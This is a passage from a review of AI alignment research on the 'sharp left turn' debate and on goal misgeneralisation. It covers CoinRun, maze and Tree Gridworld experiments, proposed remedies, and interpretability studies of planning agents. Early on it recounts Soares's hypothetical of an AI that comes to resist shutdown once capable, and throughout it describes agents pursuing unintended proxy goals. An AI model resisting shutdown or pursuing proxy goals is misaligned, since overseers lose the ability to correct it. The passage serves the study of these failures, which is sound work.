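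Soares also gives a reason that does not depend on evolution. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies them all. Training on any of these tasks therefore pushes a system toward competence. Competence doesn't determine the system's aims, and he sees no equally strong push toward the aims its designers prefer. In his example, a fictional company trains an AI in many games, and the AI learns both to avoid wishful thinking and to let certain characters remove it from play. After the left turn, avoiding wishful thinking still helps the AI reach whatever goal it has, but letting itself be removed gets in the way of that goal, so it starts to resist being shut down.

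*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues for the same conclusion on the grounds that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. This tendency helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations much more than it helps behaviour that matches human values. On this account, the main danger is not that the AI will misunderstand what its supervisors want.

Soares admits that most of the early warning he expects has already arrived, so people it has not persuaded may stay unpersuaded until it is too late. He does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He says chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that does not make an enhanced chimp more likely to give up its hunger once it understands genetic fitness.

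### Pope's objections

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution and AI training are different kinds of process. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain and its reward circuitry. The brain then learns its behaviour during one lifetime. If an animal learns something that harms its fitness, selection can only change the mix of genes in the next generation, and in most species whatever the animal learned is lost when it dies. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly and repeatedly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour.

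On Pope's account, this explains the human jump. If a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. Culture passes some of this learning to the next generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 gets through, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Ancestral brains had been improving smoothly, but the improvement mattered little until people could pass on what they learned.

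AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small ones and discarding the results. They do start each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computing than the last that perfect reuse of earlier work would speed things up only modestly. To repeat the human case, Pope says, a developer would have to do all of the following:

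- deliberately build a learning system inside the main one, with a training objective that never mentions human values;
- give this inner system billions of times more optimisation than the outer one;
- let it run without any supervision or intervention.

He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. If a rival's cars explode for that reason, a car maker learns nothing about whether its own cars are dangerous.

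Pope separately objects to the inference about motives because a modern person's brain learned its habits in the modern world. People often treat that world as deployment and the ancestral world as training, but the two populations are two training runs on different data, so it is no surprise that they behave differently. A true parallel would be one trained system that changes its behaviour when it meets new inputs.

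This second objection seems to go too far. A forager who first tasted ice cream at forty would presumably like it at once. A fixed taste would then be applied to a new option within one lifetime, as the argument about tastes requires. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, adds that the objection is not very comforting even if it holds. If what a mind ends up wanting depends so heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep training new systems on new data should expect new surprises.

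Pope thinks AI capability could rise rapidly if AIs contribute to AI research or seek out new training data for themselves, but he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study as it happens. He considers AIs that refine their own training data the riskier case, because the feedback could move them away from human values. Mowshowitz finds both processes very similar to culture, in which people work out how to teach others and create material to teach them with. Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance, though he wants researchers to measure it. Mowshowitz objects that success at today's level of ability is weak evidence about a failure that Soares predicts only at a much higher level.

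### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how people will train advanced AI, and proposes a different analogy. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a brain that learns and innate drives that reward some things and punish others, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, finds that it works, and leaves. In this analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code programmers write, learning during a lifetime to AI training, and an adult to a trained AI that never stops learning.

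When Ev returns in 2025, much of what she finds surprises her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Some take drugs to change the appetite, attention or fertility she gave them. Ice cream and video games satisfy the drives she gave people more directly than anything in the test environment could. She never managed to make people want genetic fitness for its own sake, and this mattered more as they gained power over their surroundings.

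These surprises correspond to different problems in a self-driving car. Ev installed the liking for sweetness herself, as a proxy reward for good nutrition, so ice cream is a case of reward misspecification. The attachment to Jupiter is closer to a taste in the sense used here, because Ev never rewarded it and people acquired it through learning. If the programmers take Ev's place, the liking for sugar corresponds to a proxy they wrote, even though it is the standard example of an unintended taste.

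Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete because open-ended progress requires more than passing on ideas. People also have to judge which ideas make sense and build on the ones they keep. A group with all of these abilities can keep making discoveries without outside help, and those discoveries give it options that nobody foresaw, so it repeatedly causes its own distribution shift. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models could not do this to any significant degree, but that this might soon change.

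### The opposite claim

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reverses Soares's claim, arguing that a system's grasp of human values should extend further than its capabilities because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. A reward model, which scores outcomes, often works well even when it is only a small addition to a much larger network. Checking a mathematical proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they are good at getting it. Language models pick up human values from text, where people discuss them constantly. A system that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, which is much easier than acting skilfully under uncertainty.

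Byrnes uses a super-plague as an example. He does not know how to make one, but he is against doing so, and an AI could learn the same preference long before it learned the biology needed to make one.

Millidge grants that a planner set to maximise the score from a much weaker reward model could find that model's errors, and he does not claim to fully understand how training puts values into a network. His arguments mostly concern whether an AI can tell what people want, and Soares does not dispute that it can. They show less about whether the AI will act on that knowledge, since an AI can understand a goal without having it. They would apply best to a car whose planner uses its model of what people want to evaluate each new option.

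Byrnes reconciles the two claims by arguing that each fits a different level of human supervision. If people take part in nearly every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, and the optimists' claim looks right. If the system makes discoveries on its own for a long time, its motives have to stay intact through a series of changes that nobody has checked, and the pessimists' claim becomes more plausible.

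He considers several grounds for optimism and doubts each. People might stay involved throughout, but he expects developers eventually to build systems that do not need them. An AI might be inventive only about its assigned task and never about new ways to satisfy its own drives, which he considers neither safe by default nor hopeless. Developers might also do better than Ev by using tools that show them what a network represents and by building in the intended motive directly. But that motive would have to hold through unlimited further learning, for which there is no precedent. He leans toward pessimism. He also mentions giving AIs human-like social drives and accepting whatever they come to want, as each generation more or less does with the next.

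### Comparing evolution with training a car

Engineers can correct a driving network more often than natural selection can correct a species. If the network's liking for lane paint lowers its reward, gradient descent can start to weaken that liking in the next update, whereas selection cannot act until a trait affects how many descendants animals leave. Engineers can also keep the reward fixed, while natural selection favours whatever helps at the time, so the same thick fur can help in a cold period and hurt in a warm one. But frequent correction removes only the tastes that lower the score in training, and the quiet-roads car's taste did not lower it.

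Designers also have foresight, which natural selection lacks. Even Soares concedes that people can anticipate trouble and adjust their training methods. A driving company can simulate snow, roadworks and missing lane lines before any car meets them. But Ev could test her design too, and she still missed the things that humans had yet to invent. Foresight is therefore most useful when the task stays narrow and the designers decide which new powers the system gets, and it helps less if the system creates its own options.

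The analogy is less clear when training continues as capability grows. Human brains changed little while human powers grew rapidly, so selection had almost no chance to correct human motives. Mowshowitz notes that selection did restrain culture when culture changed slowly, as when monastic movements limited their own size. A car usually becomes more capable through further training, and the updates that improve its skills can also correct its tastes. The human case is closer to that of a car that is given control over departure times or traffic signals after its training ends, or one that keeps learning by itself after release with nobody checking the results.

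The condom example doesn't settle how far people have departed from reproduction. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, counts copies of genes and estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times as many as a typical great ape species. By that measure, human intelligence has been an enormous success. He adds that if clever species regularly lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of some that died out. He also notes that contraception is thousands of years old, so it did not arrive suddenly with modern technology.

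Commenters on his essay reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total population. A gene that slightly helps its carriers and slightly harms everyone will spread even while the species shrinks. By the relative measure, people who could have many children and choose to have two are doing poorly. Byrnes notes that most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep the population steady. One commenter expects groups that have more children to replace the others in time, and another doubts that selection can work faster than culture changes.

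In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates what people aim at from how well their genes have done. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served your genes better. Most people would refuse, even though many love their children and want more. This suggests that people do not aim at fitness, but it does not show that their behaviour has harmed it so far. Soares also claims that a future run by an AI that cared about goodness only in the way we care about fitness would not be good, though he acknowledges that this is more debatable. The human record supports the claim about motives well. The evidence on results is mixed, and the size of the human population makes it hard to call the outcome a catastrophe for human genes.

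### What a single case can support

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about how much anyone can learn from one event. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause sudden jumps in ability, and let H be the human jump. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | H) / P(not G | H) = [P(H | G) / P(H | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)].

Pope objects that Soares treats H as nearly impossible without G, which would make H strong evidence for G. If culture and the loss of learning at death were enough to make the jump nearly certain even without G, the first ratio on the right is about 1 and H is no evidence about G. As an invented example, someone who gives G a 50% probability and agrees with Pope should stay at 50%. If the jump had only a 50% chance without G and was certain with it, the same person should move to 67%.

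Mowshowitz answers that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness, everyone would have found that reassuring, so the actual history must also count as evidence. This is right unless the actual history was equally likely under both hypotheses, as Pope asserts. Nobody can rerun human evolution to check, but Pope explains the jump in enough detail that the speed of human progress is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress.

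The evidence about motives holds up better, because it does not depend on how fast culture moved. A single case is enough to refute the idea that strong selection for a result must produce a mind that wants it. The human case also shows that a mind can understand the process that selected it and still want other things, as people did after they learned about genes. An AI system could therefore come to want a proxy for its training goal and keep wanting it as its abilities grow, though the human case does not show how often this happens under gradient descent.

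In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolution analogy, a character called Simplicia objects that engineers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. Her objection is especially strong for driving, which is such a task, although good performance doesn't show what the network's motives are.

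## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Computer games allow a direct test of whether an agent learned what its designers intended. The designers know exactly what earns reward, and after training they can change one feature of a level and watch what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues used games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates each level, so agents cannot succeed by memorising a few. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Unless a test required otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

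Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable but pursues the wrong goal. First, training must be varied enough to give the agent robust skills. Otherwise it memorises sequences of moves and fails when the level changes. Second, some proxy must be correlated with the intended goal in training but not in the test. They call both conditions weak, because almost every real problem needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Even when both conditions hold, an agent may not learn the proxy.

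### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level, jumps past monsters and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent ran and dodged as well as before, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

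An agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, the experimenters separately examined the agent's policy, which chooses its moves, and its critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the policy. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

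The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, so correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the policy. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic alone would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

It is less clear whether the coin attracted the agent at all. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and found that even their worst agents missed it less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it seems to have hit the coin only by chance.

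As another baseline in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a program that picks at random among moves to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, compared with 59.13% for a normally trained agent. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and getting unstuck could explain the difference. Together, these results are only weak evidence that the agent kept any tendency to seek the coin.

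However, small changes to training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level. It had therefore learned something close to the intended goal from fairly narrow evidence. This counts against the idea that a proxy, once available, is hard to remove. But both teams knew which feature to vary because they had built the proxy into the training levels themselves.

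### Mazes, keys and chests

In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The mouse ignored it and went to the corner. (Other researchers have since looked for this agent's goals inside its network.)

They also trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, and varied the size of that region. Agents trained with larger regions behaved better in the test, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the experimenters, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese. It also fits poorly with the rule of thumb that networks favour whichever goal correlates most consistently with reward, since an agent that looked for the cheese would have done better.

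A second version of the maze tested appearance instead of location. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze. In the test, it could go to either a red line or a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to follow colour or shape, since the training reward was consistent with both.

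In the last game, the agent spends one key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

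The agent's attraction to keys is the closest parallel in these games to the human liking for sweet food. The agent needed keys to earn reward and encountered them earlier and more often than the reward. It remained drawn to them after they stopped being useful. The agent also opened chests, so it had a mixture of aims, and the unintended one wasted time more than it did harm.

Langosco and colleagues also tried their formal test for goal-directed behaviour on a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from an agent pursuing a goal. For a path that wandered until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The test can therefore separate a wrong goal from incompetence in a simple case. But they generated these paths with hand-written rules instead of taking them from trained agents, so nobody has used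 the test to confirm that the CoinRun agent has a goal.

### Proxies that the experimenters planted

In all these games, the experimenters chose a proxy and then arranged the levels so that it matched the reward. The results show that a network can learn a proxy from a correct reward, which is the first premise of the argument about tastes. They do not show how often this happens when nobody arranges the levels that way. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in many of their own examples, and call for work that estimates how often features that stay fixed in training lead to wrong goals when they change.

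One of their examples is an agent, built by other researchers, that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional world. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than an agent acting at random. It could have detected the mistake, because its inputs included its past rewards. Even here, the tendency to follow was not wholly accidental, because training included a separate exercise in predicting the partner's position, although it never rewarded following.

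In another example, an agent gathers apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. Shah and colleagues trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, then let it play for 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have gathered more apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not do this. The agent's success had created the new situation, much as human inventions created an environment full of sugar. It did gather more apples once the monsters had gone, so its preference for shields was only partial.

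They also found a similar pattern in Gopher, a large language model that learned from ten worked examples in its prompt. Each example was a sum with two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. When a sum had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was.

### The tree-chopping agent

The coin, cheese and keys experiments tested what happens when the surroundings change while the agent's skill stays the same, but the argument about tastes is mainly about what happens when capability grows. Pan and colleagues varied capability in a traffic-merging task, but the designers had written the proxy into the reward. Of the examples from Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld comes closest to the argument, because the agent becomes more skilful as it learns and the reward is correct throughout.

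The world is a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees. The agent earns one point for each tree it chops, and the tree disappears. When n trees are standing and n is below ten, a new one appears with probability

r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11),

where r_min is one in a million. The chance is about 0.29 with nine trees left and 0.09 with one. With none left, it falls to one in a million. An agent that wants as many points as possible in the long run should therefore slow down when trees become scarce. There are no separate training and test periods, and nobody ever resets the grid. The agent learns continuously from everything that happens, in 256 copies of the world at once.

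At first, the agent moves at random and rarely chops a tree, so the grid stays nearly full. Any improvement in its chopping brings more reward. Its experience so far fits a policy of chopping sustainably and a policy of chopping as fast as possible equally well. The difference does not matter yet, because the agent is too unskilled to clear the grid.

The agent then becomes good at chopping trees. Its reward peaks, but once the agent has cut down the last trees in most copies of the world, the reward drops to nearly zero and stays there for a long time.

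To see how the policy had changed, Shah and colleagues took copies of it from different moments in training and tested each one with a fixed number of trees that grew back at once. They measured its affinity for trees as

affinity = (score of the policy − score of random moves) / (score of a greedy chopper − score of random moves).

Around the collapse, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three remained. After the long period of near-zero reward, this affinity fell almost to zero, and the trees grew back and the reward recovered. Eventually the agent left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. Most copies of the world then held between six and nine trees. The published plot shows one run, but other runs showed the same pattern.

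This is good evidence that a habit that is harmless in a clumsy agent can become destructive as the agent grows more skilled, even with no change in the reward and no outside interference, and that further training can remove the habit. The correction was possible because the agent was still learning when the damage occurred and because the damage was reversible, since a tree would eventually appear even on an empty grid. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and none could grow back. A car that stops learning when it leaves the factory could not correct a habit this way, and a fatal crash is irreversible.

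However, the agent may never have had a taste for fast chopping. Before the collapse, it had hardly ever seen a grid with few trees, so it may not have learned that scarcity matters. A person who empties a pond of fish without knowing that fish must breed to replace themselves has made an error of prediction, and might stop if told. Shah and colleagues count the agent's behaviour as pursuit of a wrong goal because their definition depends only on what a system does well. Under a stricter definition that requires planning, the experiment does not show whether the agent had a wrong goal. Its lesson about skill holds either way, since the trees still disappeared.

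The agent also became more skilled, but every move it could make at the end was available to it from the start. The quiet-roads car did harm when somebody gave it control over departure times or other vehicles, and none of these experiments gives an agent a new power of that kind.

### Why one proxy wins over another

The agent's choice of the yellow gem seemed to show that such agents prefer colour to shape. To investigate this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They first noticed that the original maze software shrank each image before showing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, and their first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

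They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the levels it plays. Most still chose the gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem, which a simple preference for yellow cannot explain.

This happens because images represent yellow as a combination of red and green, and the agent receives the red, green and blue parts as separate grids of numbers. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid or the green one. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks like its target. When the researchers replaced the textured background with black and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. Their choice between red and green accounted for just over half of the variation (R² = 0.56) in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

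"Prefers colour" was therefore a human description of a more arbitrary preference, which also varied by chance from one agent to another. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest checking how driving models perceive red, yellow and green on a black background, which is roughly what a traffic light looks like at night. Testing such models is difficult because a good result for one trained network may not hold for the next, even if the engineers repeat the training exactly.

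A later paper, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion about shape. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, and the tests covered 276 different pairs. In the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, shape generally had more influence than colour. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, since image networks of this kind are known to favour shape. The earlier study used a different maze, network and colours, so the two findings can both be right.

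The agents were also more consistent than their training required. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object in a pair more often. For pairs they had left out when calculating the scores, the prediction was right 89.73% of the time. This is some evidence that an agent's behaviour outside its training is more than a set of unrelated habits, but an agent can rank objects consistently without having a plan or a stored goal.

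More important for the argument about tastes, the agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second. A simplified version of the model that Brown and Young propose shows how this can happen. Give each feature a weight, and let an object's value be the sum of its features' weights. Training on a goal raises that object's value to some target T. If w is the list of weights and φ marks the goal's features with ones and all others with zeros, then

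w_new = w + [(T − φ·w) / |φ|²] φ.

Training divides the amount by which the goal's value falls short of T equally among the goal's features. Suppose, as an invented example, that T is 2 and all the weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red 1 and cross 1. If the same agent is then trained on a black cross, the cross already supplies a value of 1, so training adds only 0.5 to each feature, which leaves cross at 1.5 and black at 0.5. Red stays at 1 because the second stage included no red object. The agent now values the red cross at 2.5 and the black cross, its most recent goal, at only 2.

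In the full model, features can gain weight at different rates, and training on one feature can affect another. With 57 fitted parameters, the model described all 298 agents in the larger set, including some trained with distracting objects. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two.

This result supports the claim that a taste can persist if later training never penalises it. If chasing red objects had slowed the agent down in the second stage, training would presumably have lowered the weight on red. Brown and Young find that the order of the stages explained little of the overall variation, and they trained each agent with only one random seed. They note that much longer training might reduce the influence of early goals.

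### Attempts at a remedy

Varying the training levels works when designers know what to vary. Later researchers have tried to manage without that knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues, some of them at the company Aligned AI, had their CoinRun agent keep track of more than one possible reward. After normal training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward. The company's algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, in effect one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. In another version, a person looked at one picture for each candidate and picked the correct reward. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

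These are real gains over the normal agent's 59.13%, and the method needs only a single human choice. But the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, which hardly justifies the paper's claim that it solves the challenge. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check what produced the gains. The agent also had to see the new kind of level before the test.

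In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to supervise the maze agent. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 a description of the task and examples of the agent's runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese was always in the same part of the maze. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 choose the better run from each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

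The agent did better in the test for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese could appear. It did no better when the cheese never moved. An agent that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese then behave identically in every training maze, so even a reward designed to distinguish them would be the same for both.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed how training chooses its levels. Their method relies on *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one. If V(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ, its regret there is

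G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Ordinary training selects for a high average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the levels. A policy that follows the proxy perfectly then loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best average, so it can settle on the proxy if α is no larger than ε. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner can still score 0.99 on average.

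The alternative is to look for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary picks the levels. The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is close to 1. A policy that can see the whole level and pursues the intended goal perfectly has zero regret on every level. Unlike ordinary training, this method guarantees that any policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε under every mixture of the available levels, including whichever mixture it meets after training.

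In practice, the adversary is a program that stores levels on which the agent does badly and uses them for more training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several versions of this program in three small mazes. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal unless the two goals called for different behaviour in enough of the levels. The threshold was about 10% of levels in the corner maze and in a version of keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Together with the 2% from CoinRun, these figures suggest that the variety an agent needs depends heavily on the task.

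In the corner maze, every regret-based version succeeded at a rate of 1%. The strongest version could edit levels and was given the best possible score for each. It did well in all three mazes at every nonzero rate tested, down to one level in 100,000. But in real training, the best possible score is seldom known and has to be estimated from the agent's own results. In keys and chests, these estimates were poor because an agent rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce. There, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

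Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. If so, greater capability would make a wrong goal more dangerous but also easier for designers to find. The method still needs a reward that is correct in those rare levels and a simulator that can produce them. A search through simulated streets and traffic jams could make a car very good at choosing between them, but it would never reveal that the quiet-roads car waits until 3 a.m. unless some level let the car choose when to leave.

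## What researchers find inside networks trained on one task

An agent that runs past a coin may be seeking the end of the level, or it may have a reflex to press "right" whenever the way is clear. Watching it play seldom shows which. But researchers can record every number that a network computes between its input and its action, and those who work in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent. Evidence of a taste would include an internal representation of some outcome and a process that picks actions because they lead to it.

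### Reading and changing a network's activity

The numbers that a network computes while it processes an input are its *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from them. To test whether a driving network represents the braking of the car ahead, for example, they would record its activations on many labelled clips, train the probe on some clips and test it on the rest. If g is the list of activations, a linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

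l_k = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the answer by itself. They also compare it with a probe that sees only the raw input, or one attached to an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether behaviour changes to match. They can add the probe's weights for answer k to the activations, g′ = g + w_k, which pushes the network toward representing that answer. They can also copy in activations from a run on a different input, a technique called *activation patching*.

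### Two motives in the maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a simulated mouse through mazes to find cheese. During this network's training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and toward the top-right corner in others.

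The researchers tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent that chose its route by the length of the journey should care only about steps, so this looks more like an attraction to cheese that gets stronger when the cheese appears nearby.

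About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, that correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and replaced the activity in them with activity from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. These 11 channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, with some influence from other features of the maze.

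Changing just one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen spot while it ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must contain cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers did not find.

The researchers could also weaken the cheese motive and strengthen the corner motive. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, which suggests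 that the two motives are at least partly separate.

This is good evidence that one network can have both an intended goal and an unintended one, and that its surroundings affect which prevails. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation of a mixture of drives better than the idea of an agent with a single wrong goal. But the study does not show how the mouse finds its route, or whether it predicts where its moves will lead.

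The goal an agent's policy pursues may differ from what its critic values. The coin-collecting agent's critic valued the end wall, but its policy ran on through it. Langosco and colleagues also measured which parts of the image most affected the critic's estimate, and the wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic can learn a proxy for the reward, and the policy can then learn a proxy for what the critic values. Even if researchers found a perfect representation of passengers' interests in a driving agent's critic, the policy might still pursue something else. Langosco and colleagues add that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, the kind of internal search that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

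### Plans in a box-pushing agent

The best evidence that narrow training can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Some pushes are irreversible and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent in these studies learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. Its network performs three rounds of computation before each move. It solves more puzzles when researchers make it wait before moving, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

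Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required three things before they would call this planning. The agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read two facts about each square from the network's activations:

- whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction;
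- whether it would later push a box off the square, and in which direction.

The probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation. In some puzzles the agent seemed to plan a short route, find that it was blocked and switch to a longer one. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

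To test whether the agent acted on its plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes. The agent normally took the short path. They edited its activations to represent a plan that avoided the short path and started along the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Edits based on random probes worked about 30% of the time. Similar edits to the planned route of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

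Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of them correctly 50 steps in advance. If p is the probe's list of weights for a direction and h the activations, they made the smallest edit that raised the probe's score to a chosen level α:

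h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|².

This changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box.

A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted well, with an accuracy score (F1) of 72.3 out of 100, but editing those activations changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases. A probe's success is therefore not enough to show that the network acts on the information the probe detects. Bush and colleagues did succeed in redirecting the agent, but their hand-built levels offered a simple choice between two paths, and they repeated part of the edit at every step. One plausible explanation for the different results is that on difficult levels the network mainly plans how the boxes will move and works out the agent's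 steps from that.

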